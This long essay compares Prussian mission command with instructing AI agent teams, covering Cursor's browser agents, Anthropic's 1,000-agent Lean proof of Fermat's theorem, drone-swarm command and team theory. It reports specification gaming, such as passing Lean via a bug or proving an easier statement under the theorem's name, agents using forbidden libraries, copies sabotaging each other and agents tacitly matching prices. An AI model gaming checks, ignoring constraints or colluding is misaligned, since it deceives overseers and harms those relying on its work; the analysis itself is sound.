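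Moltke responded by taking back some of the freedom he had given. Headquarters assigned roads to the armies and, after 11 August, restricted the First and Second Armies, which had to move together, but left the Third Army much freer. Steinmetz tried to preserve his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. At Gravelotte on 18 August, he made a frontal attack before the decisive attack on the French flank had started, and his troops suffered terrible losses.

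The performance of junior officers in these wars is also disputed. Stahel reports observations that their initiative often made up for their superiors' mistakes. In *Auftragstaktik* (1987), Nelsen, a US Army major, argues that captains and lieutenants had to make decisions for which nobody had trained them, often with disastrous results. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the General Staff, was shocked by the unauthorised actions of lower commanders in 1870, but even the admiring introduction to his *Cannae* (1931) concedes that he was not always fair to the subordinate leaders of these wars. On either account, the army had delegated decisions in practice before it had taught most of its officers to make them.

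### Prescribed or free tactics

Moltke, in *Memorandum on the Effect of Improvements in Firearms on Battlefield Tactics* (1861), warned that a determined frontal attack on equally determined defenders should now fail. In 1870 French rifle fire proved him right, forcing German infantry who had attacked in columns to scatter and use whatever cover they could find. The army was slow to accept this. It kept the 1847 drill regulations, with some changes in 1876. *The Development of Infantry Doctrine* describes how the army continued to train for brave advances across more than 1,000 metres of open ground.

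Officers argued for years about who should control the scattered infantry. Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski led the "normal-tacticians", who wanted standard, binding forms of attack. They argued that men were already dispersing under fire and would disperse further if every captain chose his own method. They also did not believe that independent companies could bring mass and firepower to bear together, as an attack required. Sigismund von Schlichting led the other side, and *The Auftragstaktik Problem* summarises his reply that the thin firing lines of modern combat had already made tight control impractical. If he was right, junior leaders would make the decisions whatever the manual required, and the army could only choose whether to prepare them.

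Schlichting's side won with the drill regulations of 1888. A battalion commander now gave each company a mission and left the method to its captain. The commander could intervene directly only to correct an obvious misunderstanding, or a mistake that might pull the battle in an unintended direction. The regulations also separated parade drill from battle. In his foreword, William II ordered punishment for officers who broke the drill rules but instruction for those who misunderstood the part on battle. He threatened to retire anyone who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately gave.

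According to Schuurman, Boguslawski himself probably coined the word Auftragstaktik in 1892, as a term of abuse. German observers' studies of the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War later strengthened the case for independence. New regulations in 1906 went further by giving subordinates a duty to change or disobey an order if events had overtaken it or its author could not have known the circumstances. Subordinates who did so had to report what they had done and take full responsibility. The regulations also warned against arbitrary decisions and officers who thought they knew better.

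### How much of it was real?

Several modern writers describe a much older and tidier tradition. Muth dates Auftragstaktik to the seventeenth century and credits it with unrivalled speed and flexibility. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff 2018) calls it the highest form of military professionalism. Nelsen also admires it but was more careful about the name. He warned that nobody had ever defined it precisely, though he thought the practices it covers had grown into a consistent whole over at least eighty years. He mistakenly thought former German generals had invented the name after the Second World War, when it had already appeared in German military publications in the 1890s.

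Stahel relies on two historians, both writing in German, who examined the record more closely. Stephan Leistenschneider found that Auftragstaktik was a radical and bitterly contested innovation of the later nineteenth century and did not grow naturally out of the Prussian tradition or directly out of Scharnhorst's reforms. Marco Sigg compared theory with practice up to 1945. In the three Second World War divisions he studied, lower-level officers rarely acted independently. Radio and the custom of leading from the front let superiors supervise them closely. A German training document from 1944 put the proportions at 95% adherence to orders and 5% deviation. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending positions on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so mobile units may have had more freedom.

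Muth's counterexample comes from an American intelligence report. An American regiment needed three days of hard fighting to take a position held by a makeshift German battalion. A 22-year-old lieutenant commanded the battalion for the last two days because all his superiors had died. This is impressive evidence that training had prepared a lieutenant to do a much more senior officer's job, but it is weaker evidence of Auftragstaktik, because he may have been doing exactly what his last orders required.

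Sigg found the opposite problem among generals. Ambition, rivalry and overconfidence led them to insist on their independence even when it contradicted the intent of their orders. Some justified whatever they preferred to do by saying that their orders were to destroy the enemy.

Hitler increasingly restricted this freedom. During the winter of 1941–42 he ordered the armies in front of Moscow to stand fast, and Field Marshal von Kluge alternated between rigidly enforcing the order and allowing retreats on his own authority. In the Crimea, General von Sponeck withdrew a division against orders because he feared encirclement. A court martial sentenced him to death. Hitler commuted the sentence to imprisonment, but the SS shot him in 1944. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of delegation, and the evidence supports him. How much independence commanders had varied with their level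 of command, the available communications and the personalities involved.

### Copying the words

American officers studied the Prussian army from the 1870s on. General Philip Sheridan warned against copying the details of Prussian officer education instead of its spirit. The American army was slow to adopt even the details. In one German teaching method, officers applied a procedure to new situations. Muth recounts that American army schools took it up some thirty years late, when the Germans were already replacing it.

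Armies took much longer to formally adopt the command practice. The US Army stressed mission orders in its field manuals of 1982 and 1986, and the British army adopted mission command later that decade. *The Erosion of Mission Command Leadership in the 21st Century* (Pecher, 2008) lists an American manual of 2003 and a Canadian one of 2007. The Canadian forces credit Auftragstaktik by name in their official definition of mission command.

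Stahel argues that an army which imports a foreign idea filters it through its own habits and usually ends up with a hybrid. Sonnenberger saw this in German and American orders. German orders tend to give a unit one purpose and as few tasks as possible, while American ones assign several tasks, each with detailed instructions. Vandergriff blames the US Army's attachment to bureaucratic efficiency and things it can measure. Muth complains that the army's manuals on mission command read like a software licence, written by people who want to cover themselves, although mission command depends on trust. Pecher adds that, unlike in Moltke's time, almost anything a soldier does may become public and have political consequences, which makes superiors less willing to let a junior officer make mistakes.

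These explanations are plausible, but Muth and Vandergriff are campaigning for reform and compare American practice with a flattering account of German practice. If Sigg is right, the Americans have been failing to copy a method that the Germans themselves used inconsistently.

### What delegation required

As officers gained more freedom, they had to think more alike. Schuurman argues that war games were one of the main ways to achieve this. Two teams sat in separate rooms, each with a mission and its own forces, and sent written orders to an umpire, who worked out what happened. In the older games the umpire used dice and tables to calculate losses. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois published a version without either, in which an experienced officer judged the results and then explained his reasons. Players practised choosing a method for a mission and learned how their colleagues would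 choose. A bibliography from 1908 lists no German publications on war games from the 1850s, 11 from the 1860s and 31 from the 1870s. Each new officer had to go through this training, whereas copies of an AI model share their training from the start.

Officers also needed to believe that an honest mistake would not end their careers. In 1864 Friedrich Karl attacked the Danes at Missunde a day early, hoping to surprise them, and failed. Moltke had judged a crossing there very difficult, yet the General Staff later published the attack as an example of an enterprising spirit. Its case studies were gentle even with Steinmetz. Nelsen describes a similar attitude in training, where instructors had no approved solution, asked students for their reasoning and avoided humiliating them. Under the 1906 regulations, failing to act was worse than choosing the wrong action. This leniency encouraged both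 Alvensleben and Steinmetz, and Sigg admits that it is often hard to tell an officer who exceeds his orders from one who serves their purpose.

Finally, superiors and subordinates had to know each other. They spent years together on map exercises, walks over the ground and field exercises, until a subordinate could understand what an order left unsaid and his commander could guess how he would carry it out. The 1888 regulations came thirty years after the cabinet order of 1858, and Nelsen thinks the new approach took hold only by 1914. Heavy losses in war could destroy it much faster. In the First World War, reserve officers without the same training replaced the casualties, and commanders went back to detailed orders. In 1941, the infantry brigades of the 20th Panzer Division lost half their officers within five weeks of the start of the invasion of the Soviet Union.

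## Orders that state a purpose

Prussian commanders could leave much of an order unsaid because they had spent years with the officers who would carry it out. Armies that cannot rely on long acquaintance try to put what a subordinate needs to know into a standard form. AI developers have even more reason to write it down, since an agent usually starts a job without having worked with whoever assigned it.

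### The parts of a mission order

A mission order applies mission command to a particular job. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023), commanders decide what to do and why, and subordinate commanders decide how to do it.

Mission orders use the same five paragraphs as other orders: situation, mission, execution, support, and command and communications. The situation paragraph describes nearby enemy and friendly forces. The mission paragraph gives a task, such as holding a bridge, and its purpose. The execution paragraph contains the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and its end state, the conditions that should exist when it is over. Commanders also set constraints, which require or forbid particular actions. Following Moltke, the Air Force wants commanders to leave out anything subordinates can work out for themselves.

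Militaries disagree about whether a commander's intent should include the method. The Air Force excludes it, but the Australian doctrine used in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines intent as purpose, method and end state. Including the method probably helps subordinates while the plan is working, but they need the intent most when the plan is not working.

Each commander's intent should fit within the intent of the commander above. The US Army's 1993 operations manual also required people two levels below the commander to understand it. A lieutenant leading a platoon should therefore know what the captain wants the company to achieve and what the battalion commander wants from the captain. Before acting, the lieutenant explains the plan to the captain, which armies call briefing back, so that the captain can correct any misunderstanding.

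Good orders are only part of mission command. The Combat Studies Institute, a US Army history office, lists six principles that the Army was teaching around 2013. Two of them, a clear intent and mission orders, are things the commander issues. The other four are trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and a willingness to accept prudent risk, none of which a commander can create by writing an order.

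### One order in two forms

Suppose a battalion has withdrawn behind a river, and its ammunition trucks are still on the east side. A captain sends a lieutenant and thirty soldiers to a stone bridge. A detailed order might read:

> Leave at 0200 by the mill road and reach the stone bridge by 0400. Put one machine gun at each end and the rest of the platoon in the orchard. Let only our own troops cross. Stay until 0900, then return by the same road.

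The captain could instead write a mission order:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Situation | Enemy patrols may reach the river tonight. Forty of our trucks are approaching from the east with ammunition. |
| Task | Secure the stone bridge by 0400. |
| Purpose | The trucks need to cross. |
| End state | By 0900 all forty trucks are on the west bank. |
| Constraints | Stay within two kilometres of the bridge. Do not blow it up without permission. |
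| Captain's intent | The company keeps the river open to our supplies and closed to the enemy. |
| Battalion commander's intent | Our guns have enough ammunition to fire at noon. |

The platoon arrives at 0400 to find that a flood has destroyed the bridge, and the radio doesn't work. With the detailed order, the lieutenant can guard the ruins until 0900 or send a runner to ask for instructions. The march took two hours, so the runner will not be back before 0800. The lieutenant might guess that somebody wanted to cross, but would not know who was coming, from where, or whether they had vehicles. With the mission order, the lieutenant can look for a ford within two kilometres, check that it will bear a truck, move the platoon there and send two soldiers to redirect the column.

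Suppose the only ford is too deep for trucks, so nobody can achieve the captain's end state. The lieutenant also knows that the guns need ammunition by noon, so the platoon can unload the trucks and carry the shells across. The order includes the intent of two levels of command because the higher purpose may still be achievable when the lower one is not.

The detailed order would do better if the battalion's guns were due to shell the ford at 0600 to keep the enemy from using it. A lieutenant who used initiative and left the bridge for the ford would march thirty soldiers into the bombardment. The captain could prevent this with one more constraint, but only after foreseeing that the lieutenant might go to the ford. A commander who leaves the method open has to think about what else subordinates might run into.

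### Orders from three wars and a rescue

An American air wing in Turkey received an order of this kind during the Gulf War. Planners could not count on the wing because Turkey did not agree to let it fly until after the air campaign had begun. They told its commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, to open a second front against Iraq whenever possible. He was to attack the northern air bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in the north. According to the U.S. Air Force, Downer's wing planned its own attacks and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. It had its own refuelling, rescue and electronic-warfare aircraft and operated alone over a large part of northern Iraq, so it rarely needed to consult anyone.

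An order can be much shorter if the people already share enough knowledge. On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the US east coast with seven military helicopters. His superiors sent him to an air base in New Jersey, and for the next week he worked from the order "go help Americans". His crews flew rescue and medical teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking for guidance. The order had no end state or constraints, but any American officer that week could have supplied them.

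The Air Force's example of harmfully detailed orders is Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Planners in Nebraska sent B-52 bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude in successive attacks. They barred crews from taking evasive action on bombing runs and prescribed the bank angle for the turn afterwards. Crews knew these rules were contributing to losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The planners had changed too little in their procedures for nuclear war, for which the Air Force still wants uniform execution.

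The Air Force chose these cases to promote mission command. Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign shows the approach in a less favorable light. General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target and a line of advance, told them to reach the Suez Canal in 48 hours, and asked them not to signal for more men or vehicles. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later admitted that giving the commanders great independence without a strong controlling hand had left them uncoordinated. They knew the goal, but his orders included little about how their parts fitted together.

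### How well intent travels

In the 1990s the US Army researcher Lawrence Shattuck tested whether subordinates understand intent well enough to act on it. He recruited four active-duty battalions, two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. Each battalion's commander and staff spent a week turning it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four of the battalion's company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The company commanders believed they were practising writing orders.

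An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had blocked the companies from completing their missions, but the companies could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information for a good decision in both cases. The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do, and later compared this with what each one chose.

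In each of four battalions, four company commanders responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53%, matched their intent, but Shattuck found this count generous. In three of the matches, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the expected action by accident. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches in 32, or 34%.

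Company commanders whose decisions matched their battalion commander's had looked at where both sides' forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those whose decisions differed generally didn't mention the intent. Some wanted more information before acting, and some kept to their assigned mission when an unexpected event in a neighbouring unit's area put the battalion's larger aim at risk. A few disagreed with their commander about what a standard term meant, which can happen even in an army with official definitions. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, but the data did not suggest that those with longer service did better.

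The sample was small, and chance alone could easily have moved either rate by fifteen percentage points. The measure was also strict, because a company commander could choose something the battalion commander had not expected and still achieve the purpose. Even so, these were professional officers who had a week to study the order and were not under fire. If each level of command conveyed intent successfully at the higher rate, 53%, it would get through two levels only about 28% of the time (0.53 squared). That is a good reason to give people the intent of both levels above them in writing, instead of relying on one officer to paraphrase another.

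Some of the trouble comes from how commanders write their intent. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 American statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often did not follow the doctrine. Shattuck quotes one from a brigade commander who was proud of his clear intent statements. Most of it told each unit which hill to take or which enemy force to stop. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, the brigade commander lost patience and said that if the battalion failed, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this outburst was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one.

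### What Cursor learned about wording

Cursor's planners and workers took their orders in plain English, and Lin describes which wordings went wrong. Cursor first told the agents to implement the technical specifications for web browsers and fix bugs, and they worked in depth on features that few web pages use. In military terms, they had a task but no purpose. If they had known that people should be able to read ordinary web pages with the browser, they could have worked out which features to build first. But Cursor was building the browser to test the agents and did not intend outsiders to use it. Knowing this would not have helped the agents choose which features to build, so Cursor needed to give them a purpose that an imaginary customer would have.

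The agents also neglected aims that Cursor had not listed. Lin's team took for granted that the browser should run reasonably fast, but the agents balanced speed against their other goals only after Cursor added explicit instructions and enforced time limits. The agents also used some outside software libraries, although Cursor had told them to build the browser from scratch. Cursor solved this in a later run by naming the libraries they must not use. Lin concluded that listing specific jobs makes a model concentrate on them and implicitly gives everything else a lower priority.

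Prohibitions worked better than reminders. Telling agents to leave no partial implementations had more effect than asking them to remember to finish. This fits the role of constraints in a mission order, which is to rule out bad outcomes without directing attention to a particular task. Requests for a quantity worked better with numbers. When Cursor asked planners for many tasks, they produced a few, which technically met the request. When it asked for 20 to 100, they were much more ambitious. Cursor also found it better not to explain things the model already knew how to do, which matches Moltke's rule about what to leave out of an order.

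Cursor's agents followed poor instructions to the end, and with hundreds working at once they could do a lot of misdirected work. In the early version of the browser, they settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blamed the original specification. Lin thinks agents behave this way because developers train them to follow instructions strictly, even bad ones. A Prussian officer after 1906, by contrast, had a duty to disobey an order that no longer fit the situation.

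These are one company's observations, and Cursor did not separate the effect of the wording from the effects of its other changes. The finding about quantities is the easiest to believe, because anyone can count the tasks. The others are at least consistent with Shattuck's results, in which officers who did not refer to the purpose fell back on the task.

### A thousand agents and sixty statements

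In November 2026 Anthropic published the closest thing yet to a mission order for a large AI collective. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any integer *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean.

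Anthropic asked the agents to prove the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, and gave them a one-line description of each. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that an earlier run had proved. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. It offered no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise the work. The only messages Martin describes being sent during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time remained, with encouragement to keep going.

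The agents finished in 28.7 hours. The lead had 999 direct subordinates, while the Marine manual's rule of thumb allows seven. But the subordinates could coordinate without going through the lead, using a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each also had a private copy of the code.

Anthropic had given its agents more direction in the earlier run, which finished in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of the theorem. At first they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which statements depend on which and shows what is ready to work on. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by telling them that one mathematical object sounded important. The November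 run had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to set priorities.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The comparison makes the shorter order look more effective than it was. The November agents ran on a newer model, there were many more of them, and they started with lemmas from the first proof. The 59 milestones also helped considerably, because they gave the agents most of the route to the theorem. Anthropic still left a great deal to the agents, who had to decide how to prove each statement and who would do it.

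The order was also unusually easy to give because an automatic grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the shared code. The agents did not need to know why anyone wanted the theorem, since a valid proof of the right statement was exactly what Anthropic wanted. The captain at the bridge could not write such an order, because no program can certify that the river is closed to the enemy, and a lieutenant who reports that it is may be wrong.

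Subordinates still need to brief back when their work is checked automatically, because they may receive a task that nobody can complete. In the August run the agents wrote most of the intermediate statements themselves, and some were false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that another had expected to take days, and found that the proof needed a much deeper theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. In armies, subordinates brief back to the superior because only the superior knows what the order was supposed to mean. In mathematics a colleague can do much of the checking, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what its author intended.

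### Obeying the letter of an order

An order with a measurable end state can fail in a way that clearer writing does not easily prevent. The captain wanted forty trucks on the west bank by 0900. Suppose there is a ford that trucks can cross only when empty. The lieutenant could dump the ammunition in the orchard, drive the trucks across and report success, but the guns would have nothing to fire at noon. AI researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated test of success in a way that defeats its purpose.

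Formal proofs face a stricter test than almost any other kind of work, but even that test can be fooled. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that Lean accepted a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. An agent ordered to produce a file that Lean accepts could have exploited the bug and finished in minutes. An agent could also prove an easier statement and give it the theorem's name. To guard its August proof against both possibilities, Anthropic ran two independent checkers outside Lean and confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics.

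Officers who misread their commander's intent usually have nothing to gain by it. Most of Shattuck's company commanders who missed the intent wanted to do what their commander wanted, but had misunderstood it, ignored it or lacked the skill to achieve it. Even those who stuck to their assigned mission while the battalion's plan failed gained nothing. The nearest military example of deliberate misreading is the German generals who understood the purpose of an order to destroy the enemy well enough to argue about it, and used the order as an excuse to do what they preferred.

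Misunderstanding and gaming also need different remedies. If an officer has misunderstood, the commander can explain the purpose again, ask to hear the officer's plan and correct it. An agent may explain the purpose perfectly and still exploit the test, because developers train models partly by rewarding work that passes automatic checks. Stating the purpose may still help, since Cursor's agents often went wrong only because nobody had told them what mattered. But a developer who suspects gaming also has to improve the test, for instance by counting the shells at the guns instead of the trucks on the bank.

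Cursor's experience with quantities lies somewhere between the two problems. A planner that is asked for many tasks and writes three has met the letter of the order, but it may have misjudged how many were enough. An observer cannot tell which from the result alone, and Sigg could not always tell with German officers who exceeded their orders.

### Commanding military machines by intent

The US military now wants to give mission orders to machines. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into action by groups of uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the aim is to let any service member direct the vehicles in plain English, without a specially trained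 pilot for each one. In DIU's announcement (2026), General Frank Donovan asked for language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. That list covers most of a mission order but omits the purpose. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that by 19 November the Pentagon had advanced the program, which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed drone fleet.

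Hepworth and colleagues provide a theory for this kind of command, which they call "meaningful human command". A commander states an intent, and the machine acts freely within the limits of that intent. They propose this as an alternative to "meaningful human control", the Subject of much of the debate about autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that a person supervises a machine closely enough to understand its actions and intervene. They argue that such close supervision wastes the machine's speed and fails when the enemy jams communications.

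In one fictional example, a robot vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises too far, and to send a recommendation if a deviation will add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle explains the order back to the commander and leaves. When dust makes it more visible, it slows down, which is within its authority because this adds only 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour will add 7%. The vehicle sends a report, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives.

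The story makes the proposal easy to understand, but its happy ending is not evidence that the proposal works. The order fixed the route and set numerical limits, so it was closer to a detailed order than the theory suggests. It also did not cover the case that mattered, in which the vehicle could not send a required report. The vehicle inferred that saving the soldier's life outweighed waiting for an answer. A real machine might infer that concealment came first and stop under the trees until the radio worked. The order would also support that choice.

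Hepworth and colleagues cite earlier work that rated how far each principle of mission command applies to machines. It rated mutual trust as not applying, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. Shared understanding, intent, mission orders and initiative were rated as applying in some circumstances. Competence was rated as applying fully, and so was risk acceptance, because machines can quantify risk. The rating for risk acceptance is doubtful, since the vehicle calculated the odds on each route but the commander decided how much danger to accept for the wounded soldier and for everyone else.

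The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that command by intent breaks down when agents based on language models help to select targets. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them whenever a new radar track appears. It also interprets the order in light of what it remembers from earlier engagements. Davidovic concludes that the agent has reconceived the commander's intent rather than carried it out directly. She thinks these agents fail to meet her modest minimum for human judgement, which is that it should be a key part of any ordinary explanation of why a weapon hit one target and not another.

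Human subordinates also reinterpret orders. The company commanders Shattuck studied did what their superiors expected only a third to a half of the time, and nobody concludes that battalion commanders have stopped exercising judgement. But a captain who reinterprets an order replaces the commander's judgement with another person's, and the army can ask the captain for reasons and punish bad ones. Davidovic argues that neither testing before deployment nor supervision afterwards would be enough, because testing is too remote from the particular decision and no person could follow an agent's work in real time without another AI system to interpret it.

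Hepworth and colleagues would place responsibility on the military unit as a whole, through training, certification and rules about what each machine may do. That seems adequate for the casualty vehicle, because the commander's choice of route and priorities explains most of what happened. But if the captain at the bridge told an armed machine to keep the enemy from crossing, and the machine chose which of two approaching trucks to destroy based on its own sub-goals, the captain's order would explain very little of what happened.

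## Identical copies as subordinates

Under military doctrine, a commander can leave the method to a subordinate only if the subordinate is competent, the two trust each other, and both understand the situation in much the same way. Orders can't create these conditions, and the Prussian army spent years schooling its officers together to develop them. Copies of one AI model seem to meet all three conditions as soon as they start, because they have the same training.

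### The case for copies

The fullest arguments for copies come from writing about brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects employers to put many trainees through a course and copy only the best. He calls all the copies of one person a clan and expects its members to trust each other more than people trust their families or identical twins.

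He also describes a way for copies to earn trust without revealing secrets. Suppose one emulation knows something confidential that would persuade a colleague. Each sends a temporary copy of itself into a sealed system, where the two copies can talk freely. The system outputs only a yes or no, and both copies end. After a yes, the colleague knows that it would agree if it knew the secret, whereas a human officer with a secret can only ask for trust.

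Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied the idea of identical subordinates to armies. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties, so the emulation's owner could test those loyalties exhaustively and then staff an army, bureaucracy and police force with billions of copies. Experience might change a copy's values, but the owner could replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short time. Shulman also saw a danger that such a force could protect a permanent tyranny as well as a liberal constitution.

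Copies can also predict one another, which should let them act together without talking. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) offers some theoretical support. It proves that when a team's members act in sequence, each member, working through the team's problem alone, reaches the same solution as a manager planning for everyone.

Experiments also support this. Suppose two players who cannot communicate win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100, because these stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on such tasks. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, and models from the same family did considerably better than models from different families. The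 models did worse than people when the obvious choice depended on culture. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned elaborately only to choose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight agents played competing sellers. When Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. This kind of coordination would be useful to neighbouring military units, though regulators would object to it among sellers.

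Shared training does not guarantee a shared goal, because each agent gets its orders from its context. In another of Anthropic's experiments, copies with conflicting orders sabotaged each other. A commander can fix that by giving every copy the same goal, but the copies will still see different information.

### One goal and different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of this situation, called team theory. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The definition excludes rivalry and disloyalty, so it fits copies at least as well as people. The remaining problems are who should decide what, and what each member needs to know.

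Suppose two copies each look after one module of a program. Each module has an 80% chance of needing a repair, independently of the other, and each copy can see only its own module. Any repair needs a slot on a shared test machine, which has only one free before the deadline. If only one copy claims the slot, and does so for a needed repair, the team scores 10 points. The team scores nothing if both claim the slot, because they block each other, or if neither does.

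| Rule | Average points |
|---|---|
| Each agent claims the slot whenever its module needs repair | 3.2 |
| Each agent with a needed repair claims the slot with a 62.5% chance | 5.0 |
| Only agent 1 may claim the slot | 8.0 |
| The agents tell each other what they see, then one claims the slot | 9.6 |

Both copies will probably think of the rule in the top row, but it does badly because exactly one module needs repair only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Reserving the slot for agent 1 is the best they can do without a message. But 16% of the time, agent 1's module is fine and agent 2's is broken, and the slot is wasted because neither agent knows the state of the other's module. They lose an average of 1.6 points this way, and would lose the same amount if they were more loyal or more intelligent. A message would prevent the loss, but the agents should send one only if sending it uses fewer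 than 1.6 points.

A team can also get stuck with a poor rule. Suppose agent 2's module needs repair only 60% of the time, and only agent 2 claims the slot, which earns an average of 6.0. If agent 1 starts claiming it as well, the average falls to 4.4. If agent 2 stops, it falls to zero. If agent 1 started and agent 2 stopped at the same time, the team would earn 8.0. Team theorists call a rule person-by-person optimal when no member can improve the team's result by changing alone. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) recounts how Radner worked out the relation between this kind of optimum and the best rule for the whole team. A superior who can change both agents' rules together is therefore useful even when every subordinate is perfectly loyal.

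Being identical does help here, because two copies that knew both probabilities could each calculate that agent 1 should have the slot, and each could expect the other to reach the same answer. But when both modules have an 80% chance of needing repair, two plans are equally good. The copies then need distinct numbers and a convention, such as letting the lower-numbered agent go first.

### Finding the best plan

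Even if every copy can work out the manager's plan in principle, the calculation may take too long to be useful. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied a general model in which agents share one reward and the situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the agents' actions. The problem is to decide whether any set of rules for the agents can earn at least a given total reward in a fixed number of steps.

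| Agents and what they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole situation | P-complete: an efficient method exists |
| One agent sees part of it | PSPACE-complete: probably no efficient method exists |
| Two or more agents each see a different part | NEXP-complete: certainly no efficient method exists |

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For two or more agents, any method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Counting the possible rules gives a sense of this growth. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each step and then takes one of two actions. Over five steps there are 62 histories of observations it might have to respond to, so there are 2⁶² possible rules, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A sixth step raises the number to about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

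Giving both agents the same rule removes the need to search through pairs of rules, but the proof shows that the problem stays hard. The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles that fit together. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same complete, correct tiling. Two copies would automatically follow the same tiling, but someone still has to find a correct one.

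This result concerns only the worst case and the exactly optimal plan, while armies and AI developers usually settle for a plan that works. Many particular problems are easy, including the one about the test machine. Agents that could share every observation instantly and with no overhead would face only the one-agent problem. The theorem also applies to human teams, so it is no reason to prefer people to copies. It rules out a fast, general method for copies to deduce the best joint plan, and better models won't change that because the theorem is proven. AI collectives will need imperfect substitutes, such as fixed divisions of work, standing rules and messages, as armies do.

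### When copies need to differ

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives an example of too much agreement. Two robots start midway between two charging bays that each hold one robot. If the robots are identical and choose at the same moment, they both go to the same bay. The test machine caused similar trouble, but the agents there had different information, whereas these robots see the same thing.

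Identical agents in a ring can fail to coordinate indefinitely. Suppose each agent must choose red or blue and tries to differ from its neighbours. If they all start red and move at the same time, they all switch to blue, then all switch back, and the cycle repeats. *LoopBench* (2025), a test of language models on rings like this, left out simple deterministic methods because they provably fail in symmetric cases.

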